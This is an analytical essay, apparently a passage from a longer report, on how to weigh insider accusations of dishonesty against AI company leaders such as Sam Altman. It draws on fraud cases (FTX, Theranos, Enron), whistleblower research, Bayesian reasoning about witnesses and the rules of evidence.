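Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. According to Constantin, their letter also said that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives allegedly replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. In the summer, Casar had asked OpenAI about the break-in, and its answer did not mention the warnings. If the letter is right about them, OpenAI withheld them from a member of Congress who was investigating the break-in and would have wanted to know. The warnings became known through the New York Times.

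David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson knew what the reports included and left out, but "broken" is a judgement about the whole company and does not identify anything Altman did.

OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals, but its employees can't see the evidence, and some will conclude that talking to an outside researcher could get them fired. A fall in complaints about OpenAI in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that its leaders had become more candid.

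### The thin record on Demis Hassabis

The public record contains far fewer complaints about Hassabis's honesty than about Altman's, Musk's or Zuckerberg's. He may have behaved better, but evidence about him is also less likely to become public. No co-founder has sued him and made his old emails public. Because he works for Alphabet, investors have few statements of his to sue over. Google's lawyers have long experience settling disputes quietly, and the public doesn't know how many former DeepMind executives have signed non-disparagement agreements.

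Some evidence supports the kinder explanation, that few people have publicly accused Hassabis of dishonesty because he has given them little cause. DeepMind's staff do complain in public. In 2024 Time reported that about 200 of them had signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, and two current or former employees signed the right-to-warn letter. The military letter criticised company policy and did not accuse Hassabis of lying. Many former colleagues also work for competitors or have founded their own companies. Google has less power over them there, and they might gain from criticising him.

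Hassabis's thin public record is weak evidence in his favour, and Altman's history is a reason not to make much of it. In October 2023 a newspaper reader would have found little about Altman's honesty, although Sutskever says he had by then been considering removing Altman for at least a year. The complaints became public because the board dismissed Altman, reporters investigated and Musk sued. None of that has happened to Hassabis on a comparable scale.

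Before giving more weight to the silence of Hassabis's former colleagues, an outsider would need to know how many people who worked directly for him have signed agreements restricting what they can say, how many complaints about him reached Alphabet's management, and what happened to those complaints. An independent researcher could also survey former senior staff of all five companies anonymously, asking everyone the same questions, after the companies had released them from any agreement not to speak. If Hassabis's former colleagues described misleading assurances about as often as Altman's did, the difference between the two men's public records would mostly reflect who had been sued. If they rarely described any, their answers would be much better evidence of his candour than their present silence.

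## Whether early insider warnings predicted fraud at other companies

Even if every former colleague were free to talk, their complaints would help forecast a leader's conduct only if such complaints were much more common before serious misconduct than otherwise. People who believe that complaints predict misconduct usually cite companies in other industries, especially the crypto exchange FTX and the blood-testing company Theranos. Enron, the energy-trading company that collapsed in 2001, is an older example.

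### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay launched the crypto trading firm Alameda Research in 2017. Most early staff belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reason to do the most good, and donors from the movement supplied the first money. In 2023, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* described the warnings that followed.

In early April 2018, four Alameda executives called Bankman-Fried into a meeting, offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive, and threatened to quit if he refused. A planning document for the meeting contained accusations that he was "misreporting numbers", had failed to tell investors about poor results and had dismissed calls for better accounting. It also contained the prediction that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused, and the management team resigned,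 along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees.

Around the same time, according to four people who knew about the conversations, Mac Aulay and others warned three prominent effective altruists: the philosophers Will MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run a large grant-making organisation. The warnings were about Bankman-Fried's honesty and his taking full ownership of Alameda after promising to share it. Two people said the listeners treated the matter as "he said-she said". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had reported on the movement's doubts soon after FTX went bankrupt. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because an independent investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond.

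In 2022 Elon Musk asked MacAskill by text whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" FTX collapsed that November with more than $8 billion of customers' money gone, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

The people who left Alameda in April 2018 could not have detected this fraud, because prosecutors dated it from 2019, the year Bankman-Fried founded FTX. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by one of the employees who left, says they had no first-hand knowledge of FTX's improper relationship with Alameda. None of those who raised concerns told TIME that they had warned of a specific crime or foreseen anything so large.

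They did see something similar on a smaller scale. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, recalled that Bankman-Fried didn't separate the firm's own capital from its trading capital: "It was all one pool." The SEC later alleged that he had made no meaningful distinction between FTX customers' money and Alameda's. Bouscal was speaking after the collapse, when the importance of this detail was obvious. The planning document is better evidence because the executives wrote it four years earlier and complained about the accounting in it.

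### Theranos and Enron

Elizabeth Holmes's company, Theranos, claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, later testified that before the company offered the tests to the public in September 2013, he had told Holmes they were not ready. In April 2014 Tyler Shultz, a young employee, emailed Holmes about failed quality checks and the way the company handled inconvenient results. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, sent an insulting reply, and Shultz resigned. His grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, was a Theranos director and at first believed Holmes.

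Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory and left in the same month as Shultz, wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories in September 2015. Its inspectors arrived within weeks and found problems that put patients in immediate jeopardy. All three former employees also talked to John Carreyrou, whose reports in the Wall Street Journal began that October.

The insiders had mostly warned, correctly, that patients were getting unreliable test results. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges that concerned patients.

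In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at Enron, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, about specific partnerships that the company was using to hide losses. She feared that Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay asked Enron's usual law firm to look into it, and the lawyers saw no need for a wider investigation. The company went bankrupt in December.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) credits the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with blowing the whistle on Enron, although Watkins is often called the whistleblower. The credit goes to whoever first started a scandal on its way to the public, and by the study's reckoning the newspaper did so before Watkins. Her memo was accurate, but it gave less than four months' notice.

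### Warnings about facts and warnings about character

The Theranos employees made claims that outsiders could check. An inspector could read the quality-control records or run the same blood on a standard machine without forming any opinion of Holmes. An auditor could have examined the partnerships Watkins named. These warnings worked because the insiders had detected misconduct that was already happening.

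Only some of the Alameda warnings could be checked. A share register would have shown who owned the company, and an accountant could have found out whether anyone knew how much money it had. The leaders of a charitable movement had no way to test the warning that "Sam will lie", which was a judgement about character. But they could have asked to see the register and the accounts, and nothing in TIME's reporting suggests that they did.

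A warning about misconduct that hasn't begun can only be a judgement about character. The worry about AI company leaders is mostly about what they might do later with more power, so FTX is the closest parallel. Theranos is a better parallel for claims like Mira Murati's that Altman misreported the lawyers' view of a safety review. Even if she is right, her claim alone is weak evidence about his future conduct.

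### Why the famous cases give no prediction rate

People remember the warnings at FTX, Theranos and Enron because the frauds came out. These cases show that insider warnings sometimes come before fraud, but not how often such warnings turn out to be right, because they leave out every company where insiders complained and no fraud came to light.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 are committing serious fraud. At 60 of those 100, an insider has warned someone that the chief executive is dishonest, so the hit rate is 60%. Insiders have made the same complaint at 5% of the honest companies.

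| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider warned | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| No warning | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A warning would be alarming in this scenario, because 60 of the 105 companies with warnings (57%) are fraudulent. Now suppose that people often fall out with the ambitious founders they work for, and that insiders complain at 40% of the honest companies.

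| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider warned | 60 | 360 | 420 |
| No warning | 40 | 540 | 580 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is still 60%, but only 14% of the companies with a warning are fraudulent, compared with 10% of all companies, so a warning adds very little information. A list of famous frauds, however long, can't show which of these two cases is true, because every company on it comes from the "Fraud" column.

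A warning is weaker evidence of fraud when fraud is rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 companies were committing a fraud like FTX's, and the false-alarm rate were the low 5%, about 56 companies would have warnings and six of those, or 11%, would be fraudulent.

The false-alarm rate probably differs between kinds of complaint. Employees at honest laboratories rarely report that quality checks are failing, so Shultz's email may belong in something like the first table. "The founder lies to people" is a much more common complaint, and may belong nearer the second. These are guesses, because reporters seldom return to complaints about founders who turned out to be honest, and most of those complaints are not publicly known.

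### Harsh complaints that no fraud finding followed

In February 1981 Jef Raskin, who had started Apple's Macintosh project, sent the company's president a memo complaining that Steve Jobs missed appointments, showed bad judgement and presented other people's ideas as his own. Jobs went on to lead Apple for many years, and no court or regulator found that he had committed fraud.

In 2006 an internal review of Apple's share options found that Jobs had known about or recommended some favourable grant dates, though it said he did not understand what this meant for the accounts. The SEC charged two former Apple executives but not Jobs. Raskin's memo was about how Jobs treated colleagues, so the options finding does not confirm it. If any irregularity in the next 25 years counted as confirmation, almost every warning would eventually be judged correct.

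Benchmark, an investor with a seat on Uber's board, sued Travis Kalanick for fraud in August 2017, alleging that he had hidden misconduct at the company to win control of three more board seats. He denied it. Benchmark dropped the suit in January 2018, when another investor's deal with Uber went through. No court decided whether the charge was true, so nobody can say whether the case belongs in the "Fraud" or the "No fraud" column. Many disputes between founders and insiders end without a ruling, as did the Loopt executives' complaints about Altman.

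These examples come from a search for complaints without a fraud finding, so we can't estimate a false-alarm rate from them, just as we can't estimate a hit rate from FTX. They do show that some complaints belong in the "No fraud" column.

### How much fraud stays hidden

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that investigators catch about a third of corporate frauds, so the absence of a fraud finding is only limited evidence that no fraud occurred.

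The estimate relies on the extra scrutiny that some companies faced because they shared an auditor, Arthur Andersen, with Enron. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After Enron collapsed, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) examined them closely. Dyck and his co-authors looked only at misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the new scrutiny could expose it but came too late to deter it.

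Suppose, with invented figures, that misconduct came to light at 3% of ordinary companies and at 9% of former Andersen clients. If misconduct had been equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny would have caught a third of it, or less if the new auditors also missed some.

The detection rate ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on the kind of misconduct measured. The best single estimate was 33% (95% confidence interval, 24% to 45%). Dividing the number of detected frauds by this rate gave the paper's main estimate, that about 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year (interval, 7% to 14%). A much larger share, 41%, misstated their accounts in ways that went beyond clerical error.

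The calculation depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies before 2001. In support, Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies in which, despite Andersen's reputation, its clients restated their accounts about as often as similar companies did. A more important weakness for comparisons with individual leaders is that almost all the cases settled. Dyck and colleagues could not establish that anyone intended to deceive, so they call the misconduct "alleged fraud."

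Undetected fraud makes warnings look less accurate to an outsider than they are. In the first table, 60 of the 105 companies with a warning were fraudulent. If investigators exposed only a third of those frauds, an outsider would see 20 exposures and 85 apparent false alarms, and would conclude that a warning is right 19% of the time instead of 57%. Warnings may prompt investigations, which would narrow the gap. Still, when a founder's defenders point out that nobody proved anything, they are relying on investigations that miss a lot of fraud.

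The study covers large listed companies up to 2005 and measures what they told investors. OpenAI is still private and fewer outsiders check its accounts, so any fraud there may be harder to detect. The figures also don't cover chief executives who mislead only directors or colleagues.

### Who exposes fraud

The 2009 paper on whistleblowers started with 2,171 investor lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. Dyck and colleagues kept only those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed dismissed cases, small settlements and other suits that looked frivolous or didn't fit, which left 216. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the problem.

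Employees exposed the fraud in 17% of the cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10%, and the SEC in 7%. Employees have an advantage over almost everyone else because they can learn about a fraud by doing their ordinary jobs, without having to look for it.

That 17% counts only the cases in which an employee was the first to expose the fraud, so it isn't the same as the hit rate in the tables. It leaves out cases, such as Watkins's, in which an employee complained privately and somebody else exposed the fraud. Some employees may also have tipped off reporters in secret, as the authors acknowledge. The hit rate for private complaints could therefore be far higher than 17%. The sample contains only alleged frauds, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

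The paper is more useful on why insiders speak. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. In an earlier version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that the rewards improved detection without producing more frivolous suits. This is one of the few pieces of evidence that the number of warnings can rise without an increase in false ones.

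Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities because they had spoken up. The health care result suggests that money affects who comes forward, which matters at AI companies because many of their staff hold shares.

### Internal complaints and later lawsuits

The best data suggest that companies with more internal complaints tend to have fewer problems. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports made through the hotlines of more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer lawsuits.

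Stubben and Welch's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a summary of an earlier draft, gives the size of the effect. A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation above average, a typical amount of variation between companies, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 8.9% less in settlements the next year. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

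They think managers use the reports to fix problems before anyone sues. Another possible explanation is that well-run companies both encourage staff to report problems and get sued less. Companies whose managers are better protected from shareholders used their hotlines less, which fits either explanation.

For AI companies, the finding is mainly a reason not to judge them by the number of internal reports. If OpenAI's hotline received 500 reports and xAI's received five, a sensible first guess would be that OpenAI's staff trusted their hotline more. But very little of the data resembles the complaints about Altman or Musk. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 15.7% concerned business integrity, and only 0.7% concerned accounting. The researchers couldn't read the text of any report. The explanation that hotlines help managers fix problems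 early is also most plausible when the complaints aren't about the managers themselves. A chief executive who learns from the hotline that a warehouse is unsafe can repair it, but he may be the person least likely to act on a report that his colleagues think he lies.

### Executives' records outside work

In *Executives’ ‘Off-the-Job’ Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014) instead tested whether executives who broke rules outside work were more likely to commit fraud. They ran background checks on chief executives and finance chiefs and counted offences such as drunk driving, disturbing the peace and traffic violations. Those with a record were more likely to be named later in an SEC release for fraudulent reporting.

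In a 2011 draft, the probability of fraud was about 120% higher at companies whose chief executive had a record, according to Accounting Today's *Executives' Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud*. That probability is still low if fraud is rare. For example, if one in 100 executives with clean records committed fraud, about two in 100 of those with records would.

The records did not predict honest accounting errors or fraud by other people at the company, so they seem to reflect something about the executive and not just a badly run workplace. This gives some support to the idea that disregard for rules carries over from one setting to another. The records also provide a cleaner test than the famous cases, because the police and courts made them for their own reasons, whereas reporters collected many of the complaints about Altman after his dismissal.

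Davidson and colleagues acknowledged several limits. Their samples were small because background checks are expensive, and they deliberately included a far higher proportion of fraudulent companies than exists in reality. They could study only the frauds that the SEC detected and pursued. Certain kinds of executives may also end up at certain kinds of companies. The study is further limited as evidence about AI company leaders because it did not test whether colleagues' opinions, which are not official records, predict anything.

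### What the SEC's counts can show

Regulators' files should be a good place to look for the missing false-alarm rate, because regulators receive warnings before anyone knows how they will turn out. But the totals they publish don't give that rate. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency received about 27,000 whistleblower tips that year and paid more than $60 million to 48 people whose information had led to successful cases.

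Dividing 48 by 27,000 gives 0.18%, which would mean that almost every tip was a false alarm. Excluding the roughly 12,000 tips sent by two people raises the figure to 0.32%. Counting all 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals that the SEC received that year, a total reported by the law firm Orrick (2026), lowers it to 0.09%.

None of these percentages measures how often tips are right. The SEC pays only when a case brings in more than $1 million in penalties and the whistleblower volunteered original information that helped. In the same year it refused awards to 275 people, but a refusal doesn't mean the tip was false. The SEC can refuse because its staff never used the information or had already asked for it. Several people may also report the same fraud.

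Awards also come long after the tips. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the 2026 fiscal year. *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (WilmerHale, 2026) reports that the agency's enforcement actions fell to 348 in the same year. These figures don't show that tips became more accurate, because the awards were mostly for older cases and the number of actions depends on what the SEC's leaders choose to pursue.

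The totals also combine tips from insiders and outsiders, and many of the tips aren't about chief executives. Only 11% of the 2025 tips were about companies' disclosures and finances, while more than half alleged market manipulation or fraudulent offerings. Only the SEC has the files needed to calculate a usable rate. It would have to take the tips in which an employee accused a chief executive of dishonesty, follow each for perhaps ten years, and count the frauds that emerged.

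## How much a contested account should change a belief

Nobody has measured how often colleagues are right when they call a chief executive dishonest, so anyone judging a leader from such accounts has to estimate how strong each one is as evidence. Probability theory shows only how to combine these estimates and how much miscounting the witnesses can distort the result.

### The claim and its alternative

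The claim considered here is "this leader often deceives colleagues when it serves him". Deceiving includes lying, misleading someone with a true statement, and withholding a fact so that they go on believing something false. "Often" could mean several times a year, on matters that affect what colleagues decide. If the claim is false, the leader deceives colleagues no more than most chief executives do, though he may still do it sometimes.

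It is hard to tell from conflicting assurances alone whether a leader meant to deceive. He may have lied, or he may have told each person what they wanted to hear and believed it as he said it, which is roughly how Ronan Farrow came to see Altman. Evidence that the leader knew the truth when he spoke makes it much easier to distinguish between these explanations.

### Bayes' rule and eight witnesses

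Odds are another way of writing a probability. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance that a claim is true for every four that it is false, or 20%. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a piece of evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 40% of cashiers who work for deceitful managers would complain of being lied to, and 20% of those who work for ordinary managers would. A complaint from Ruth's cashier then has a ratio of 2. If cashiers complained equally often under both kinds of manager, the ratio would be 1 and the complaint would not change the probability that Ruth is deceitful. Rule 401 in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) similarly defines evidence as relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less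 probable.

This example describes no real leader. The odds start at 1 to 4. Eight independent witnesses each say that the leader deceived them, and each account has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds. Eight doublings multiply the odds by 256, which makes them 256 to 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

Now suppose that eight people still accuse the leader, but six of them are repeating stories they heard from the other two. Once the two have told their stories, the repetitions are about equally probable whether or not the claim is true, so each has a ratio of 1. Only the two original accounts change the odds, from 1:4 to 4:4, or 50%.

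The table shows the probability for different numbers of independent sources and different ratios, always starting from 20%.

| Independent sources | Ratio of 1.2 each | Ratio of 2 each | Ratio of 4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 26% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 30% | 67% | 94% |
| 5 | 38% | 89% | over 99% |
| 8 | 52% | 98% | over 99% |

The starting odds matter most when there are few sources. Someone who began at 5% instead of 20% would still reach 93% after eight independent witnesses with a ratio of 2, but only 17% after two. Starting odds should be based on how often comparable executives deceive their colleagues, which nobody has measured. Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice, for example by starting at 40% because of press coverage of a leader and then multiplying the odds by a ratio for that coverage.

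### What an impression of lying is worth

Witnesses often say they could tell that someone was lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

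People called 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths deceptive, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (47/39). If one statement in ten were a lie, only about 12% of the statements people called deceptive would be lies. Eight independent judgments of this quality, all calling a statement deceptive, would raise the probability that it was a lie from 20% to only about 52%.

Colleagues know each other better than the strangers used in most of the experiments, but Bond and DePaulo report that long-term acquaintances also scored within a few points of 50%. They also found that people who badly want to be believed look deceptive whether or not they are lying. So Altman's manner under cross-examination, Mira Murati's long pause before answering "Not always" and Tasha McCauley's nervousness are poor evidence of who was telling the truth.

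*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). A chief executive who forgets what he promised last week may seem like a liar to his staff for that reason alone, which makes complaints about the honesty of badly organised leaders harder to rely on.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely catch a lie by watching the liar. They usually find out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or another person. Murati checked with another person when she asked OpenAI's lawyer, Jason Kwon, about the safety review. If Kwon told her what she says he told her, her account should get a much higher ratio than 1.2, because it doesn't depend on her ability to read Altman's face.

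### Counting the OpenAI witnesses

In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told jurors that five witnesses had called Altman "a liar under oath", according to Associated Press' *Lawyers for Elon Musk and OpenAI make their final case* (2026). The five were Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Murati, Helen Toner and McCauley. "Liar" is stronger than some of the reported testimony. Murati, for example, described one false statement and said that Altman was not always honest.

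Five independent witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a probability from 20% to 89%. But much of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that she was also his source for an alleged attempt by Altman to set her against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Sutskever thought Murati had also given him the texts between Altman and Greg Brockman. He wrote in his memo that another colleague, Diane Yoon, had attended meetings between Altman and Murati, and he named Peter Welinder as a witness to another matter. Sutskever did not speak to Yoon, and as far as he knew nobody on the board spoke to Welinder, though either might have given a separate account.

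Sutskever had some experience of his own, because Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things. Toner and McCauley heard many, but not all, of their examples from Sutskever and Murati. In testimony quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner listed Altman's resistance to board oversight separately from the concerns two executives had raised. The two directors also knew first-hand that nobody had told them about ChatGPT's release, but they were describing the same omission by the company, so on that point they are closer to one source than two.

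Musk's complaints come from his own dealings with Altman and don't depend on Murati. But he would probably have attacked Altman's honesty in this lawsuit whether or not Altman often deceived colleagues, so the likelihood ratio for his complaints is close to 1.

That leaves about three sources: Murati, Sutskever's own dealings with Altman, and the directors' own experience. If each has a ratio of 2, together they would raise 20% to 67%. A stricter reader might count Sutskever and Murati as one source, because he told the court they had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", as Reuters reported, and their memories may have influenced each other. The result would then be 50%. The starting odds and the ratios are invented, so these percentages illustrate how much the number of sources matters and are not estimates of Altman's honesty.

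Witnesses who have never met can also agree because they were in similar situations. If most chief executives give their staff soothing and inconsistent answers, eight unconnected employees might complain about an ordinary chief executive. This lowers the likelihood ratio of each such complaint, even if no employee copied another's account.

### What philosophers add about testimony

David Hume argued in 1748 that people trust testimony because they have learned from experience that it usually matches the facts, and that the more improbable an event is, the stronger the testimony for it has to be. He advised suspicion when witnesses contradict each other, are few, have doubtful characters, gain from what they say, hesitate, or insist too violently. Most of this has held up, though research on lie detection gives little support to his advice about hesitation.

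Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that trusting other people is natural and comes before any such checking. In 1992 C. A. J. Coady added that Hume's test is circular, since most of what anyone calls "experience" came from other people. The same problem faces an outsider judging AI company leaders, who can compare Murati's testimony with a transcript or a news report, but those come from other people too.

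The philosophers of science Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann analyzed cases in which several witnesses are each only partly reliable. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* describes how their reports raise confidence when they fit together, other things being equal, if the sources are independent. One odd consequence, which Bovens and Hartmann discuss in their chapter *Testimony* (2003), is that independent witnesses can sometimes make an unlikely story more credible than a likely one.

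In a simple example, two witnesses at a police line-up each have a 50% chance of knowing the culprit, and otherwise pick someone at random. If there are two suspects and both witnesses pick the same one, the probability that they are right is 90%. If there are 100 suspects, it is 99%, even though each suspect was much less likely to be guilty at the start, because witnesses who are guessing are much less likely to agree by chance when there are more suspects.

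Agreement between accusers is stronger evidence when the accusation is specific. Two colleagues who each call Altman untrustworthy could easily agree by chance, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation if two colleagues who had never discussed him each described the same false statement about the same safety review. The OpenAI record contains no clear case of this stronger kind of agreement, because Sutskever's account of the safety review came from Murati.

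Agreement between reports normally adds evidence only if each report carries some weight alone. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, reviews formal results that philosophers take to show this. The eight-witness example illustrates why, since eight ratios of 1 multiply to 1. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) points out that these results don't apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. Two habitual gossips might deserve no belief separately. But if both mention, without having spoken to each other, that Ruth was holding a broken thermometer when she lied about the oven, they probably both saw something.

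### What raises or lowers the ratio

A witness's stake in a dispute matters because it changes how likely they would be to speak if the claim were false. Suppose a rival would accuse a leader 90% of the time if the claim were true and 75% of the time if it were false. The rival's accusation is then only 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true. A former colleague with no stake might speak up 20% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false, which makes the colleague's accusation 4 times as likely if the claim is true. The colleague's accusation should therefore change a belief more than the rival's, even though the rival is far more likely to make one.

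Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed OpenAI's lawyers to question Musk about his incentives. "He's asking for billions of dollars", she said, to compete with OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's motives fair game in upcoming OpenAI trial, judge says* (2026). Musk gave up his claim to damages for himself before the trial. He still wanted the court to remove Altman and direct billions to OpenAI's charitable arm, and the Associated Press noted that a win could derail OpenAI's plans to sell shares. Musk's AI company would have benefited from these outcomes even if he received nothing from the judgment.

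Heavily discounting rivals' accounts can mean losing useful evidence. People who decide that a leader is deceiving them have a good reason to leave, and experienced AI researchers who leave often join or start a competitor. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Someone who ignored every rival would miss the accounts of many of the people who had worked most closely with Altman.

Murati wrote her critical memo in 2022 and Sutskever wrote his in 2023, before either had a company that competed with OpenAI, so later rivalry can't explain what they wrote. It could still have influenced what they said in 2025 and 2026. It is also not certain that Sutskever left because of Altman's conduct. Asked under oath why he left, he answered, "I had a big new vision", and said it suited a new company better. He may have been tactful, but his answer doesn't support the idea that he became a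 rival because of what he had seen. It is therefore sensible to discount an accusation heavily if someone first makes it as a competitor, but only slightly if they had already put it in writing as a colleague.

People seldom invent statements that hurt themselves, so Sutskever's admission that it "didn't occur" to him to check his claims with the people he had named is among the most believable things in his deposition. It made him look careless about one of the most important documents of his career. The admission also makes the memo itself weaker evidence.

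A retraction has its own likelihood ratio, which depends on why the witness retracted. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal while OpenAI seemed close to collapse. Suppose someone under such pressure would express regret 60% of the time if his accusation was true and 80% of the time if it was false. The regret would then have a ratio of 0.75 and would lower the accusation's ratio from, say, 2 to 1.5. If he had said that he asked Kwon and found the accusation was wrong, the ratio would have fallen much further. He regretted the vote but never withdrew the memo, so the discount should be small.

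A contested account should carry more weight when it includes specific details that somebody can check. Murati named a model review, a department and a lawyer who could contradict her, and someone inventing a story would usually avoid making it so easy for OpenAI to disprove. McCauley's phrase "toxic culture of lying" contains no detail that anyone could disprove, so a mistaken or dishonest witness could use it more safely.

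Documents remove doubts about memory, but only for what they record. Altman's signature on OpenAI's 2023 share papers is nearly conclusive evidence that he signed them, but it might have a likelihood ratio of only 2 or 3 as evidence that he lied when he said he didn't know the terms.

Favourable testimony has a ratio below 1. Suppose 45% of a deceitful leader's close colleagues are convinced he is honest, compared with 90% of an ordinary leader's. Joshua Achiam's testimony that Altman had been honest with him would then have a ratio of 45/90, or one half, enough to cancel one accusation with a ratio of 2. But the claim is about deceiving people "when it serves him", so Achiam's experience counts for less if Altman had little to gain by misleading him.

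Signatures on the letter asking for Altman's return deserve even less weight. One signer, Rosie Campbell, worked on safety at OpenAI and later testified in the trial. She signed because she feared colleagues would otherwise go to Microsoft, which she expected to care less about AI safety, according to a court report republished by Sarkari Forms.

### Grading the source and the information separately

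Intelligence services in NATO countries commonly give a report two grades. A letter from A to E rates how reliable the source has been, and a number from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable) rates how credible the information is. F and 6 mean that nobody can judge. Because the grades are separate, a trusted agent can pass on a doubtful rumour without his reputation making it look more credible.

Rating sources and claims separately would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. They might have given Sutskever a B, for "usually reliable", because they had worked with him for years. His claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out was third-hand and nobody had checked it, so it might have received a 4, for "doubtful". Murati's account of the safety review might have received a B and a 3, for "possibly true", until someone spoke to Kwon. Readers of the Wall Street Journal's report on Loopt would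 have to give the anonymous executives in it an F, which means that readers can't judge their reliability, not that they are unreliable. The Journal's reporters know the names and could give a better-informed rating.

### What courts exclude, and why a risk assessor may use it

American courts often exclude evidence even though its likelihood ratio is above 1. *Rule 403. Excluding Relevant Evidence for Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time* (Justia) lets a judge exclude evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its probative value.

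Courts also generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Opposing lawyers can't cross-examine the person who made it. The rule has many exceptions, and a party's own statements can usually be used against it.

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Gonzalez Rogers applied these rules to evidence on both sides of the argument about Altman. She excluded a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article about his dismissal, including the parts that lawyers had read aloud in McCauley's deposition. She allowed questions about an article in The Economist because Toner and McCauley had written it and could answer for it. She also barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling the jury that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation. They could say only that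 the company had consulted lawyers, because anything more would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself".

The rule against using character to prove conduct has a different purpose. Its drafters accepted that character can be relevant, but thought it usually proves little and can lead jurors to punish a bad person instead of deciding what happened. Their worry seems justified. According to the law review article *Character Assassination*, many federal courts readily admit criminal defendants' earlier bad acts under an exception, with "predictably explosive effects" on juries. When Congress considered the rules, a House committee also feared a "swearing contest between conflicting character witnesses", according to notes in Justia's *Rule 405*, although the final rule allows opinions about character where character is admissible.

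A risk assessor, such as a director or regulator forecasting what a leader will do, has a different job from a jury's. A jury decides once whether someone did a particular thing, and its verdict can take away a defendant's freedom or a large sum of money. An assessor can revise her forecast next month, and can respond to a moderate risk with a mild measure, such as having the head of safety report directly to the board. She can also call the person a hearsay witness quoted, which a juror must not do. And she needs to consider character, because she would otherwise have almost no evidence for predicting future conduct.

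The reasons for the legal rules still apply to the assessor. A vivid story about a dishonest founder can sway her as much as a juror, and no opposing lawyer will correct her. She should give hearsay a likelihood ratio close to 1 until she has traced its source, and use the same ratio for the same kind of evidence at every company. Writing the ratios down before working out whom they favour would help.

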